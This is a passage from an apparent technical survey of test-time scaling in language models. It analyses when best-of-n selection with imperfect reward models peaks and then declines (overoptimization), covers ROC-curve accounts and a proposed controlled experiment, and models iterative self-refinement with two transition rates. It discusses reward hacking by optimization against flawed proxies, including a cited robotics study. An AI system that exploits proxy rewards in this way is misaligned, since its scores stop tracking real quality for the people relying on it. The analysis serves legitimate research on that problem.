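| Correct: mean, spread | 1.0, 1.0 | 4.5, 5.9 |
| Incorrect: mean, spread | 0.0, 1.3 | 2.3, 4.9 |
| Pattern suggested by means and spreads | Rises, then falls | Rises |
| Actual pattern | Rises, then falls | Rises, then falls |

The exponentials aren't normally distributed, so the condition doesn't strictly apply to them. But a researcher who has only the second set of scores and compares variances will reach the wrong conclusion, and real scores often fail tests of normality on their original scale.

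Tail weight can also change when the scores are rescaled. Taking the exponential of normally distributed scores gives them a heavy tail as defined by Kwa and colleagues, who note that rescaling can sometimes turn a heavy-tailed reward into a light-tailed one. Raising each score's distance from the maximum to the power c multiplies κ by c. Rescaling changes what a method selects if the method uses the size of the scores, as soft best-of-n and reinforcement learning do. But for best-of-n, a plot showing that a reward model's scores have a light tail is weak evidence in either direction.

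The central claim of Yano and colleagues still holds, because whether the best correct answer scores higher than the best incorrect one doesn't depend on the scale of the reward scores. Only the means, spreads and crossover formula need restating.

### The start of the ROC curve

For any score threshold, the true-positive rate is the share of correct answers that score above it, and the false-positive rate is the share of incorrect answers that do. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves down from the top. Rescaling the scores doesn't change the curve. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) credits Dorner and colleagues with a 2025 analysis of how the ROC curve governs the trade-off between accuracy and computation, and adds the generating model's coverage to that account.

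The slope of the curve at a given threshold is the ratio of correct to incorrect answers there, with each counted as a share of its own group. Call the slope at the very start L. As n grows, the selected answer comes from ever closer to the top of the ranking, so accuracy approaches

pL / (pL + 1 − p).

| Slope at the start of the curve | Accuracy at large n | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite | Approaches 1 | Normal scores with σc > σw |
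| A positive number L | Levels off at pL/(pL + 1 − p) | Independent power-law error, where L = 1 |
| Zero | Approaches 0 | Normal scores with σw > σc |

If the curve never gets steeper from left to right, higher-ranked answers are always at least as likely to be correct, and best-of-n accuracy never falls as n grows. A decline on a single problem requires a stretch near the start that is shallower than what follows. If that stretch is tiny, it barely affects A, the area under the whole curve. For example, the earlier proxy that overrated a wrong answer once in 10,000 draws has an area of 0.9999, but its accuracy still declines at large n.

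Tests that only pass or fail an answer give the middle row. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) studies a verifier that accepts a correct answer with probability τ and an incorrect one with probability f. The system submits a random accepted answer, and it fails if there is none. Each draw is accepted and correct with probability τp, and accepted at all with probability s = τp + f(1 − p), so the chance of success after n draws is

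(τp/s) · (1 − (1 − s)^n).

If p = 0.1, τ = 0.9 and f = 0.05, success is 9% at n = 1, 34% at n = 5 and 63% at n = 20, and it levels off at 67%. If f were zero, success would be 38% at n = 5 and 85% at n = 20, and would approach 100%. The effect of false positives is hard to see at small n because they lower success by at most nf. On a single problem, this curve never falls as n grows, so false positives from a pass-or-fail test can explain a plateau but not a decline.

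A verifier's false-positive rate depends on which model wrote the answers. In one set of natural-language reasoning results from *Variation in Verification* (2025), two verifiers each accepted more than half of the strongest generating model's incorrect answers. A ROC curve measured on one model's answers may therefore be a poor predictor of how the verifier will perform on another's.

The crossover formula also has a version that ignores scale. If some increasing function of the scores makes both distributions normal, then converting both rates to standard normal quantiles turns the ROC curve into a straight line with intercept a = (μc − μw)/σc and slope b = σw/σc. The crossover becomes

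n = exp(a² / (2(b − 1)²)),

which still gives 260 for the earlier example after exponentiation. It is just as sensitive as before, because it is the same number.

If attempts are independent, the complete ROC curve and p mathematically determine best-of-n accuracy at every n, so checking that they agree doesn't test the theory. An experiment can test a claim about the unmeasured start of the curve, such as that the straight line continues there. This is also the hardest part to measure, because accuracy at n = 1,000 depends mainly on the top 0.1% of answers, and a pool of 10,000 has only ten of those. A fair held-out test would be to fit the line at false-positive rates above 1%, extend it to lower rates, and predict accuracy at n = 10,000 on new answers to many problems.

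## How the explanations disagree about the peak, and an experiment to separate them

The four accounts of overoptimization predict that n\*, the number of samples at which gold reward is highest, depends on different measurable quantities. The formulas below assume gold rewards between 0 and 1.

| Account | What sets n\* | Formula | Fall or levelling off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted curve | Constants α and β | log n\* ≈ 1 + (α/2β)² | Falls if β is above zero |
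| Limited preference data | Number of comparisons M | No peak; gains level off at an n that grows between √M and M | Levels off |
| Average error with coverage | Coverage coefficient C and reward error ε | (C/ε)^(2/3) for graded rewards, C∞·log(1/ε) for right-or-wrong answers | Allows a fall but doesn't require one |
| Competing tails | Means μ and spreads σ of correct and incorrect scores | Crossover at exp((μc − μw)²/(2(σw − σc)²)), often well beyond the peak | Falls if incorrect answers dominate the top scores; otherwise rises or levels off |

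The third row gives the value of n at which the regret bound is lowest. The comparisons below treat this value as a prediction of n\* because the theory gives no other prediction.

The accounts also differ in how much the quantity that each one ties to n\* must change for n\* to double. On the fitted curve with α = 1 and β = 0.25, raising α/β by 8% doubles n\*. In the tail example with a crossover at 260 samples, the gap between the spreads has to shrink by about 6%. For graded rewards, the average error has to fall by almost two-thirds. Under the preference-data account, the levelling-off point doubles when M grows by a factor of two to four. Changing one quantity by a known amount and measuring the shift in n\* is therefore a better test than measuring n\* once.

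### Four changes that pull the accounts apart

Unlike the other three accounts, the fitted curve makes no prediction about any of these changes, because an experimenter would have to fit α and β again afterwards.

The first change is to collect more preference data. Under the preference-data account, four times as many comparisons moves the levelling-off point by a factor of between two and four. Under the average-error account, the peak shifts only if ε falls. If ε shrinks as 1/√M, a common rate in statistics, quadrupling M halves ε and raises n\* by a factor of 1.6. Under the tail account, n\* moves only if the extra data changes which answers get the top scores.

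Label noise separates the explanations more sharply. Aouad and colleagues prove an upper bound that is the same for exact and noisy labels, so flipping some labels at fixed M doesn't change it. But flipping labels raises ε, which should lower n\* under the average-error account.

The second change is a stronger reference policy with the same reward error. An experimenter can imitate this by discarding wrong answers at random. Discarding five of every nine wrong answers raises the success rate p from 0.1 to 0.2, which halves the coverage coefficient, 1/p, without changing the score distribution of either correct or incorrect answers. The average-error account predicts that n\* falls by half for right-or-wrong answers, or by 37% under the formula for graded rewards.

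The tail account predicts a much smaller shift. In the earlier example with normal scores (means of 1 and 0, spreads of 1 and 1.3), correct answers are most over-represented at a score of about 2.4, whatever p is. After the change, the share of all answers above that score rises only from 3.4% to 3.9%, and the peak, computed by numerical integration, moves from about n = 23 to about n = 20.

The third change lowers the average error but leaves the top of the ranking alone. The experimenter re-sorts the lower 90% of the answers so that more of the correct ones rank above incorrect ones. This can affect which answer is selected only when all n draws come from that lower 90%, which happens with probability 0.9^n, or less than 0.003% at n = 100. Gold reward at larger n therefore stays almost unchanged, and so does a peak well beyond n = 100, unless the re-sorting creates a higher peak at small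 n. Under the average-error account, however, cutting ε to an eighth should quadruple n\* for graded rewards.

The fourth change adds a few high-scoring wrong answers. Gui and colleagues prove that altering only the top share δ of a ranking can change average gold reward by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^n of its range. So an error that affects one answer in 10,000 has little effect until n reaches the thousands. Raising the scores of some wrong answers above all others comes close to this limit. If those answers make up a share δ of the pool, n draws miss them all with probability about e^(−δn), so accuracy falls to roughly e^(−δn) times its previous value.

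Suppose the old accuracy grows by a fraction g each time n is multiplied by e (about 2.7). The new curve peaks where that gain equals the loss from the planted answers, which is at δn = g, so

n\* ≈ g/δ.

If g is 0.06, one planted answer per 1,000 puts the peak near n = 60, and one per 10,000 puts it near n = 600. If ε was 0.2 before planting, one planted answer per 1,000 raises ε² from 0.04 to at most 0.041, and the average-error formula lowers n\* by less than 1%. This contrast depends on starting with a mediocre proxy, because the planted answers would make up most of ε if the proxy were nearly exact.

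| Change | Limited preference data | Average error with coverage | Competing tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four times as many comparisons | × 2 to 4 | × 1.6 if ε halves | Moves only if the top of the ranking changes |
| p raised from 0.1 to 0.2, scores unchanged | No shift | × 0.5 to 0.63 | × 0.9 in the example |
| ε cut to an eighth, top tenth unchanged | No shift | × 4 for graded rewards | No shift if n\* is well above 100 |
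| One planted wrong answer per 1,000 | No shift | Less than 1% | New peak near n = 60 in the example |

Repairing the lower ranks and inserting errors at the top best distinguish the average-error explanation from the tail-behaviour one, because in each case one predicts a large shift and the other predicts almost none.

### What published interventions found

Simulations by Gui and colleagues show that average error alone can't determine n\*. They drew gold rewards from a uniform distribution and added errors of different shapes, scaled to give a chosen correlation between proxy and gold reward. At a correlation of 0.5, the root-mean-square error is 1.73 standard deviations of gold reward for every error shape. With errors of that size, normal errors of constant spread produced no peak up to n = 512. Heavy-tailed errors (Student's t with 2.5 degrees of freedom) produced a peak at n = 12,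 and normal errors that were widest for the worst answers produced one at n = 4.

The shift in the peak also depended on the shape of the errors. For the heavy-tailed errors, raising the correlation to 0.95 cut the error by a factor of 5.3 and moved the peak from 12 to 32, so the peak grew as about the 0.6 power of the reduction in error, close to the 2/3 in the regret bound. For the errors that were widest on bad answers, cutting the error by a factor of 2.3 moved the peak from 4 to 32, a power of about 2.5. In a separate calculation for right-or-wrong answers, using t-distributed errors with 3 degrees of freedom, the best n was still 11 after Gui and colleagues tripled every error. These results come from invented scores, so they rule out a general law linking n\* to ε but don't show which errors real reward models make.

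Some kinds of scoring error never produce a peak. *Majority of the Bests* (2025) adds exponentially distributed noise to a perfect reward and finds that best-of-n accuracy with unlimited samples lies between p and 1. For p = 0.3, the earlier formula for the start of the ROC curve gives a limit of 54% with noise of scale 1 and 76% with noise of scale ½. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) considers a scorer that only accepts or rejects, and derives the same plateau given earlier for tests with false positives.

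Two experiments trained reward models on altered labels. Aouad and colleagues flipped about a third of the labels, but compared the heights of the peaks, not their positions. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), proxies trained on swapped labels chose among up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and the proxy trained on clean labels served as the gold reward. Best-of-n gained less as more labels were swapped, and gained nothing when half were swapped, although every proxy's own scores kept rising with n. The effect also depended on which labels were swapped. Swapping 30% of the labels reversed 40% of the proxy's preferences when the swaps were concentrated on pairs that were hard to tell apart, but 23% when they were on easy pairs. The number of comparisons and the rate of label errors therefore don't determine how wrong the proxy will be.

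The study closest to a controlled change of the scorer comes from robotics. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a robot policy propose up to 75 short action sequences at a time. A physics simulator predicted the result of each sequence and scored it for safety and progress. They put errors into this simulator, either by adding 10 centimetres of noise to the predicted positions of objects or by making the simulated arm respond too weakly or too strongly. They did not change the policy or the environment in which it acted.

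Over all 60 tasks, the share of episodes completed safely rose from 43.8% at n = 1 to 47.0% at n = 75 with the faulty simulators, compared with 49.8% for an accurate one. The errors removed nearly half of the gain but didn't reverse it. The clear reversals came from tasks that Khattar and colleagues selected because they showed the effect. For example, success at handing over a can of soda fell from 50% at n = 5 to 10% at n = 75. Each point covers ten episodes, so successes fell from five to one, and an exact test gives a p-value of 0.14 even before correcting for the selection.

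A comparison on saved decisions is more convincing. Khattar and colleagues took the same 75 candidate actions at each decision and applied a rule that considers only actions predicted to be safe. The rule picked an actually unsafe action at 95 decisions when it used the first five candidates and at 161 when it used all 75, because the larger set included more of the simulator's mistakes. But the experiment tested only one size of each kind of error, so it can't show how n\* depends on the amount of error.

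Comparing existing reward models can't replace such changes. Gui and colleagues examined 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers per prompt. In six of the 65 combinations, all in programming, the answers in the top eighth of the ranking were correct less often than average. In one of the six, accuracy peaked at n = 2 and fell 5.9 percentage points by n = 32. Accuracy at the top of the ranking predicted where a limit on n would help with an AUROC of 0.983, compared with 0.972 for ordinary ranking accuracy, a difference within the noise. Models that did badly at the top of the ranking also tended to do badly on average, so these data can't separate the two causes.

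None of these studies changed the average error and the top of the ranking separately in a real reward model and measured n\* after each change.

### The proposed experiment

The experiment needs one large bank of answers with gold scores. The scores should be graded rather than right-or-wrong, because the average-error account predicts much larger shifts for graded rewards. All the proxies rank the same answers, so differences between their curves can't come from differences in the samples.

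Some of the proxies are edited copies of one real reward model. In one copy, the experimenter re-sorts the lower 90% of the ranking until ε falls to an eighth of its original value. In others, the experimenter plants low-reward answers at the top, at rates of one in 100, one in 1,000 and one in 10,000. To imitate a stronger reference policy, the experimenter discards poor answers at random from the bank.

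These edits could refute the average-error formula, but they can't refute the tail account in its general form, because best-of-n performance can be calculated from the ranks and gold scores. To test every account, the experimenter also has to retrain the proxy. One version is trained on 10,000 extra comparisons between randomly chosen answers, and another on 10,000 extra comparisons between answers that the original proxy ranked in its top 1%. Both versions get the same number of comparisons from the same questions, so the preference-data account predicts the same levelling-off point for both. If the first version ends up with the lower ε but the second makes fewer mistakes among top-ranked answers, the average-error account predicts a larger n\* for the first, while the tail account predicts a larger n\* for the second.

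The researchers use half of the questions to set each account's adjustable constants, such as the unknown factor in the regret bound. For each question in the other half, they measure the success rate, the average error and the score distributions on half of the answers, and compute the curve from the rest. They publish their predictions before computing any of these curves. The fitted curve and the tail account predict gold reward at every n, while the average-error account predicts only the position of the peak.

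*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* shows that such forecasts can fail. With a simulated pass-or-fail verifier, its model used 32 answers per problem to predict accuracy up to n = 8,192. The model's average error was 1.9 percentage points, compared with 7.6 for a power law. But when the system picked the answer with the highest verifier score on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, the model's error was 3.3 points and the power law's was 1.6.

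Predictions for single questions or groups of questions matter because averages can hide opposite effects. In the programming data of Gui and colleagues, the answers that Eurus-RM-7B ranked highest were correct 13 points more often than average when Llama-3-8B wrote them, and 13 points less often when Claude 3 Haiku did. The combined difference for all four generating models was close to zero.

The gold scores also need checking. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compares automatic marking with hand marking and finds that automatic marking overstated accuracy at every n, with more false positives on harder benchmarks. If false positives are common among the top-ranked answers, they can hide a real fall in accuracy, so hand checking should concentrate on those answers.

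### How many questions the experiment needs

The peak is hard to locate because gold reward changes so little around it. Let x = log n. Near the maximum, the curve is approximately

V(x) = V\* − ½c(x − x\*)²,

where c measures how sharply it bends. In the example with normal scores and in the one with α = 1 and β = 0.25, c is roughly 0.03. Using twice the best n then costs ½ × 0.03 × (log 2)², or 0.7 percentage points of accuracy. Gui and colleagues ran into this problem with the Tulu reward model on 500 mathematics problems. The exact calculation from their pool put the peak at n = 68, but various ways of smoothing the same data put it anywhere from 6 to 45.

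Suppose each question's own curve has some slope at x\*, and let s be the standard deviation of these slopes across questions. The error in the estimated peak is the error in the average slope divided by c, so with Q questions the standard error of x\* is s/(c√Q). To compare two proxies on the same questions, let r be the correlation between their slopes. Detecting a doubling of n\* with 80% power at the 5% significance level requires log 2 to be at least 2.8 standard errors of the difference, which gives

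Q = 2(1 − r) · (2.8·s / (c·log 2))².

The Tulu results give a rough value for s. The 95% interval for the change in accuracy between n = 64 and n = 256 had a half-width of 1.7 points. This implies that the change had a standard deviation of at most 0.19 across problems, or 0.14 per unit increase in ln n.

| Curvature c | Spread of slopes s | Questions needed if r = 0 | Questions needed if r = 0.5 |
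|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.10 | 360 | 180 |
| 0.03 | 0.14 | 710 | 360 |
| 0.015 | 0.14 | 2,800 | 1,400 |

The calculation assumes that questions are independent, that both proxies have the same s and c, and that the change shifts the curve along the log n axis without changing its shape. It also assumes that the average slope over a fourfold range of n closely approximates the slope at the peak, where individual questions may vary more. An experimenter should estimate s, c and r in a pilot before choosing a number.

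Larger changes to the proxy require fewer questions, because Q is inversely proportional to the square of the predicted shift in log n\*. With c = 0.03, s = 0.14 and r = 0, detecting a shift by a factor of 1.6 takes about 1,500 questions, and detecting a fourfold shift takes about 180. The design therefore cuts ε to an eighth instead of a half.

The size of the bank limits the largest usable n. With m answers per question, the standard estimate of best-of-n performance gives the top answer a weight of n/m and each lower answer 1 − n/m times the weight of the one above. This is equivalent to averaging about 2m/n − 1 equally weighted answers, which is 19 answers at n = m/10 and one at n = m. A bank of 10,000 is therefore informative up to about n = 1,000. It also has a 37% chance of containing no example of an error that occurs once in 10,000 answers. If we expect the peak to move from around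 n = 50 to around n = 100, 2,000 answers per question should be enough, or 1.4 million answers for 710 questions.

Even with 10,000 answers to a single question, the standard error of accuracy at n = 100 can be as high as 3.5 points. Accuracy at n\* usually differs from accuracy at twice n\* by much less than that, so researchers should judge single-question forecasts by their error over the whole curve.

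The effect of planted errors is easier to test by measuring accuracy well beyond the peak. One planted answer per 1,000 should cut accuracy at n = 1,000 to 37% of what it was, for instance from 60% to 22%. If the change varies across questions with a standard deviation of 50 points, testing 50 questions gives a standard error of about 7 points.

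## Theories of iterative refinement

Iterative refinement can correct a wrong answer or make a correct one wrong, and the simplest theory of it includes only these two events. In best-of-n, generating more answers doesn't change a correct one, so the only possible error after that is selecting a wrong answer instead.

### Two transition rates

Let c be the probability that a refinement round keeps a correct answer correct, and r the probability that it repairs a wrong one. If p_t is the accuracy after t rounds, then

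p_t = c·p_(t−1) + r·(1 − p_(t−1)) = r + (c − r)·p_(t−1).

Accuracy stops changing at the value L for which L = r + (c − r)L, so

L = r/(1 − c + r).

Subtracting one equation from the other shows that each round multiplies the distance from L by c − r:

p_t = L + (c − r)^t · (p_0 − L).

If c = 0.95 and r = 0.20, the limit is 0.20/0.25, or 80%, and each round leaves three-quarters of the remaining distance.

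| Rounds | Accuracy from a start of 50% | Accuracy from a start of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 90.0% |
| 1 | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| 2 | 63.1% | 85.6% |
| 5 | 72.9% | 82.4% |
| 10 | 78.3% | 80.6% |

The fall from 90% is more informative than the rise from 50%, which fits almost any theory of refinement. A theory in which rounds can only improve answers can't explain the fall.

The two-state theory also predicts that answers keep changing after accuracy has levelled off. At a plateau of 80% accuracy, each round makes 5% of the correct answers wrong and corrects 20% of the wrong ones, which is 4% of all problems in each direction. If accuracy instead levels off because the model has fixed every error it can recognise, answers should stop changing. Counting the changes at the plateau separates the two explanations.

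Two special cases connect refinement to repeated sampling. If c = 1, the failure rate after t rounds is (1 − p_0)(1 − r)^t, and if r also equals p_0, this is the pass@k failure rate for t + 1 attempts. If c = r, the chance of a correct revision doesn't depend on whether the previous answer was correct, so accuracy is r after every round.

The limit is hard to forecast from a small experiment. Suppose a researcher revises one answer to each of 500 problems, and half of the answers are correct at the start. With the values in the example above, the standard errors would be 1.4 points for c and 2.5 points for r. A small change in c changes the limit by about three times as much, so the forecast of 80% has a standard error of about 5 points.

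### Forecasts from a single round

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, write the same result as

Acc_t = Upp − α^t (Upp − Acc_0).

Acc_0 is the accuracy before any revision, Acc_t is the accuracy after t rounds, Upp is the limit L, and α is c − r. Upp is described as an upper bound, although accuracy that starts above it should fall toward it.

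They tested eight models, including Llama3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4 Turbo, on eight datasets covering mathematics, programming, instruction following and question answering. In each round, the model saw its last answer and answered the question again. The researchers measured c and r on a single round and used them to forecast accuracy over five rounds.

The predicted and observed curves match at round one by definition, so only the later rounds, which were held out, test the forecast. The researchers compared the curves by eye and found that they agreed closely. The test is harder to pass when α is large. If α is 0.3, 70% of the total change happens in the first round, and most theories would predict little change afterwards.

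The paper's formula for the repair rate on multiple-choice questions needs checking before anyone reuses it. The printed formula sums over the wrong options, weighting each by its probability, but doesn't divide by the total probability of a wrong answer. If the model is right 70% of the time and repairs 20% of its errors, the formula gives 0.06 instead of 0.20.

In the paper's strongest test, the researchers set the starting accuracy of Llama3-8B-Instruct to 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100%, and accuracy converged to the same value each time. It therefore fell in the runs that started highest, which counts against any theory in which rounds of refinement can only raise accuracy.

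This result is more convincing for written answers than for multiple choice. For written answers, the researchers started a random share of the questions with a correct answer and the rest with a wrong one. Some of the wrong answers were correct solutions cut short, which may be easier to repair than natural mistakes. For multiple choice, they assigned starting probabilities to the options. If they calculated the later rounds from the model's measured probabilities of switching between options, arithmetic almost guaranteed convergence to a single value.

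### MarkovScale and a hidden identity

In *MarkovScale*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the same two-state model to decide when to refine and when to stop. They tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and QwQ-32B on five mathematics benchmarks, with a maximum of 8 to 64 rounds. For the distilled Qwen model, they compared the predicted accuracy limit with the accuracy plain refinement reached. The error averaged 2.88 percentage points and was at most 0.1 points on three of the five benchmarks.

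Whether this is a successful forecast depends on which rounds supplied the rates. Suppose a researcher counts transitions over a whole run of T rounds. Each repair adds one correct answer and each spoiled answer removes one, so repairs minus losses must equal the overall change in the number of correct answers. Rearranging gives

L − average accuracy over the run = (p_T − p_0)/(T·(1 − c + r)),

where the average covers the answers that entered each round. This holds for any sequence of right and wrong answers, even if the two-state theory is false. With T = 64, a total rise of 10 points and 1 − c + r = 0.25, the predicted limit is within 0.6 points of the run's average accuracy. If the run spends most of its rounds on a plateau, that average is also close to the final accuracy.

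I suspect the rates and the final accuracies came from the same runs, because an error of 0.1 points is too small for a real forecast. For this model, the reported accuracy of plain refinement varied with the number of rounds by 0.8 points on MATH-500, 2.5 on AMC 2023, 10 on AIME 2025 and 17 on AIME 2024. It was nearly constant only on GSM8K. A fair test would measure c and r in the first two or three rounds and use them to predict the accuracy at round 64.

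The theory also includes a margin σ for modelling error, and refinement should help when starting accuracy is below L + σ. Unless researchers fix σ in advance, they can use it to explain away a failed prediction.

With at most eight rounds, the Qwen model scored 95.0% on MATH-500 with the full method and 91.2% without its two rules, one for skipping refinement and one for stopping it. Removing either rule alone didn't change accuracy. But the method also uses a separate reward model to estimate whether each answer is correct. The two-state theory doesn't include this information, so the gain doesn't show that the theory is right.

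### When two rates are not enough

The theory assumes that c and r are the same for every problem. If they vary between problems, the benchmark average is a mixture of geometric curves, which need not be geometric itself. Pass@k similarly averages over problems of different difficulty.

Suppose a benchmark has two equal groups of problems. Both start at 60% accuracy and have c = 0.93, but the repair rate is 0.63 in one group and 0.03 in the other. The last column shows the forecast calculated from the benchmark's average rates in round one.

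| Rounds | Group with r = 0.63 | Group with r = 0.03 | Whole benchmark | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 1 | 81.0% | 57.0% | 69.0% | 69.0% |
| 2 | 87.3% | 54.3% | 70.8% | 74.4% |
| 5 | 89.9% | 47.7% | 68.8% | 80.8% |
| Limit | 90.0% | 30.0% | 60.0% | 82.5% |

The benchmark's accuracy peaks after two rounds and then falls, although accuracy within each group moves in only one direction. This peak occurs without a scorer, so a peak in accuracy alone isn't enough to diagnose reward hacking. The mixture of groups is visible in the repair rate, which falls from 33% in round one to 21% in round two and 16% in round three because the easily repaired errors disappear first.

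The two-state formula can also fail when answers don't influence each other. On the earlier benchmark with success rates of 0.9 and 0.1, replacing each answer with a fresh attempt in every round gives average rates of c = 0.82 and r = 0.18. If an experimenter gives every problem a correct starting answer, the formula predicts 82% accuracy after one round, but the true figure is 50% because fresh attempts ignore the starting answer.

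Llama3-8B-Instruct showed no sign of a strong mixture. Yang and colleagues found that its c and r stayed nearly constant over several rounds.

The rates changed much more in *Adaptive Replay Refinement* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026). Its revision procedure always picks the most probable next token, so once a revision reproduces its input exactly, all later revisions will too. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on MATH-500, 35% of the initial solutions reached such a fixed point after one revision and 75% by the end of the budget. Changes to the final answer became rare after four revisions. This plateau comes from answers that have stopped changing, whereas the two-state theory predicts a balance between repairs and losses. The difference from Yang and colleagues' results with Llama3-8B-Instruct may come from the decoding method, since they sampled their revisions at random.

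Even on a single problem, knowing whether the current answer is correct may not be enough to predict whether the next one will be. Suppose half of the wrong answers contain a slip that the model repairs 50% of the time, and half come from a misconception that it repairs 2% of the time. The repair rate is 26% in the first round, but 18% in the second among answers that are still wrong. This can happen even when the model is given only its last answer, because the text of that answer contains more information than whether it is correct.

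Earlier attempts included in the prompt can also affect the next answer. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts containing only the last solution with prompts containing all previous ones. On the LiveCodeBench programming benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Flash improved over successive rounds when it saw only the last solution, but its accuracy stayed flat when it saw them all. A single pair of rates therefore can't describe both kinds of prompt.

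Each way the theory could fail needs its own measurement.

| Possible failure | Measurement | Result if the theory holds |
|---|---|---|
| Problems have different rates | Start many runs on each problem from both right and wrong answers, and estimate c and r for each problem | The estimates differ only by sampling noise |
| Rates change between rounds | Give the same set of answers to the model as if they came from round 1 and from round 5 | The rates are equal |
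| Some wrong answers are harder to repair | On each problem, compare new wrong answers with ones that survived several rounds | The repair rates are equal |
| Earlier attempts matter | Keep the question and the last answer fixed, and change the earlier attempts in the prompt | The rates are equal |

A model rarely gets easy problems wrong or hard problems right, so an ordinary run contains little information about r on easy problems or c on hard ones. Starting each problem from both right and wrong answers provides that information.

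### Refinement against fresh samples

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on a single attempt, and each round of refinement corrects a wrong answer with constant probability r. The probability that an initial attempt and t rounds of refinement all fail to produce a correct answer is (1 − p)(1 − r)^t, compared with (1 − p)^(t+1) for t + 1 independent attempts. Refinement is therefore more likely than independent sampling to find a correct answer only if r is greater than p.

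If a fresh attempt is correct with probability p = 0.5 and a revision fixes a wrong answer with probability r = 0.2, a first answer and five revisions all fail 16% of the time, whereas six fresh attempts all fail 1.6% of the time. Refinement has a better chance of outperforming fresh attempts on hard problems, where p is small and a partly correct answer might give the model something to build on. Either method can find a correct answer and still fail to return it.

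Gu and colleagues found that independent sampling beat refinement on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition and LiveCodeBench. They matched the number of solutions but not the compute, because models wrote much shorter reasoning when the prompt included previous solutions. With full histories of up to eight solutions, the average reasoning length fell below 2,000 tokens.

One of the three explanations considered for the gap is that independent sampling combines several answers, whereas refinement usually returns only the last. Applying the same voting or best-of-n selection to the refined answers narrowed the gap in some cases but didn't close it. With near-perfect selection, the gap sometimes grew, so the refined sets must have contained correct answers for fewer problems than the independent samples did.

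A second explanation is that long prompts impair the model. The researchers added up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code to the prompt before independent sampling. Gemini 2.5 Flash's single-attempt accuracy was 62.2% without the extra text and 63.2% with 32,000 tokens of it, a difference within the noise. This is good evidence that length alone is not the cause.

The favoured explanation for the gap between refinement and independent sampling is that the model explores too little during refinement because it copies its previous solutions. Solutions from refinement were more similar to each other than independent ones were. For Gemini 2.5 Flash's programs, the average similarity was 0.96 under refinement and 0.88 under independent sampling, out of a maximum of 1. In Qwen3-14B, attention patterns also linked new solutions to matching parts of old ones. These observations fit the explanation,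 but they don't show that similarity causes the gap.

Gu and colleagues came closer to an intervention by drawing several independent answers from prompts that already contained previous solutions. When they drew one answer per prompt, including more previous solutions improved accuracy. But drawing more answers from these prompts helped little, and the original prompt did better when they drew many. The shorter reasoning on prompts with previous solutions could also contribute to this result. Requiring equally long reasoning in both conditions would show how much it contributes.

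Rance, Pizzati and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling*, tested the exploration account more directly. They define an attractor as a set of answers that refinement is unlikely to leave once it enters. They ran three refinement methods with three models on three benchmarks of mathematics and games. On average, 53.8% of runs entered an attractor within the first four states, ranging from 23.3% to 88.7%.

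To see whether this did harm, they compared pairs of runs on the same question in which both runs ended in attractors. In 15.4% of pairs, exactly one of the two attractors contained only wrong answers, so the model could evidently reach a correct answer, but one run got stuck among wrong ones. They estimate that escaping such attractors would raise accuracy by at least 5.8 percentage points.

The intervention was to choose one of several models at random for each call. With this change, the share of runs that entered an attractor early was 21.2 percentage points lower than with the strongest model alone. The share of problems for which it found a correct answer was also 3.3 percentage points higher than with parallel sampling. The parallel samples came from the same mixture of models, so the extra models' knowledge can't by itself explain that gain.

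The drop in attractors is less certain than the gain in solved problems, because the researchers identified attractors by how similar the texts were. Models with different writing styles could make a run look more varied even if its reasoning stayed the same.

Switching models also made refinement more likely to lose a correct answer. In one test, refinement found the most correct answers during the run when the strongest model made about 83% of the calls, but final accuracy was highest when that model made all of them. In the two-state theory, switching therefore raised r on some problems but lowered c. Gradually shifting back to the strongest model during the run, which was meant to reduce these losses, raised final accuracy for one of the three refinement methods by 2.2 points on olympiad mathematics and 2.3 points on games.

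*How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) compares direct answers, independent sampling and revision on 350 tasks fixed before any model was run. Five inexpensive models answered directly and with independent sampling, but only DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3-Next-80B also used revision. On mathematics and programming, revision meant one round of criticism and rewriting. On the app workflows and computer-terminal tasks, the model reviewed its progress after every two steps. The table shows the average change from a direct answer for these two models.

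| Task | Revision | Gains and losses | Best of the two sampling methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (60 tasks) | +0.8 points | 2 gained, 1 lost | +4.2 points |
| Programming (100 tasks) | −0.5 points | 0 gained, 1 lost | +3.0 points |
| App workflows (160 tasks) | −7.2 points | 11 gained, 34 lost | +2.2 points |
| Computer terminal (30 tasks) | −5.0 points | 0 gained, 3 lost | 0 |

The last column somewhat overstates sampling's performance, because it reports the better of two sampling methods, chosen after the results were known. Mathematics answers from DeepSeek cost 9.6 cents with revision and 17.6 cents with the better sampling method. Both had the same spending cap, but revision used less of it.

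One round of revision helps exactly when starting accuracy is below r/(r + d), where r is the share of wrong answers repaired and d is the share of correct answers lost. Since d = 1 − c, this threshold equals the limit L. DeepSeek solved 99 of the 100 programming tasks without revision. Even if revision repaired half of its errors, it would help only if it spoiled fewer than one in 198 correct answers.

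Not every transition reflects a change in reasoning. DeepSeek's only loss in programming occurred when a critique was cut off and the system then submitted an empty answer. One of its two gains in mathematics replaced an empty answer. To measure reasoning, the theory would need a third state for missing answers.

This comparison changed the selection rule while keeping the sampled answers fixed, so it directly manipulated the factor that selection-based explanations rely on. It did not similarly manipulate what causes revision to correct wrong answers or lose correct ones.

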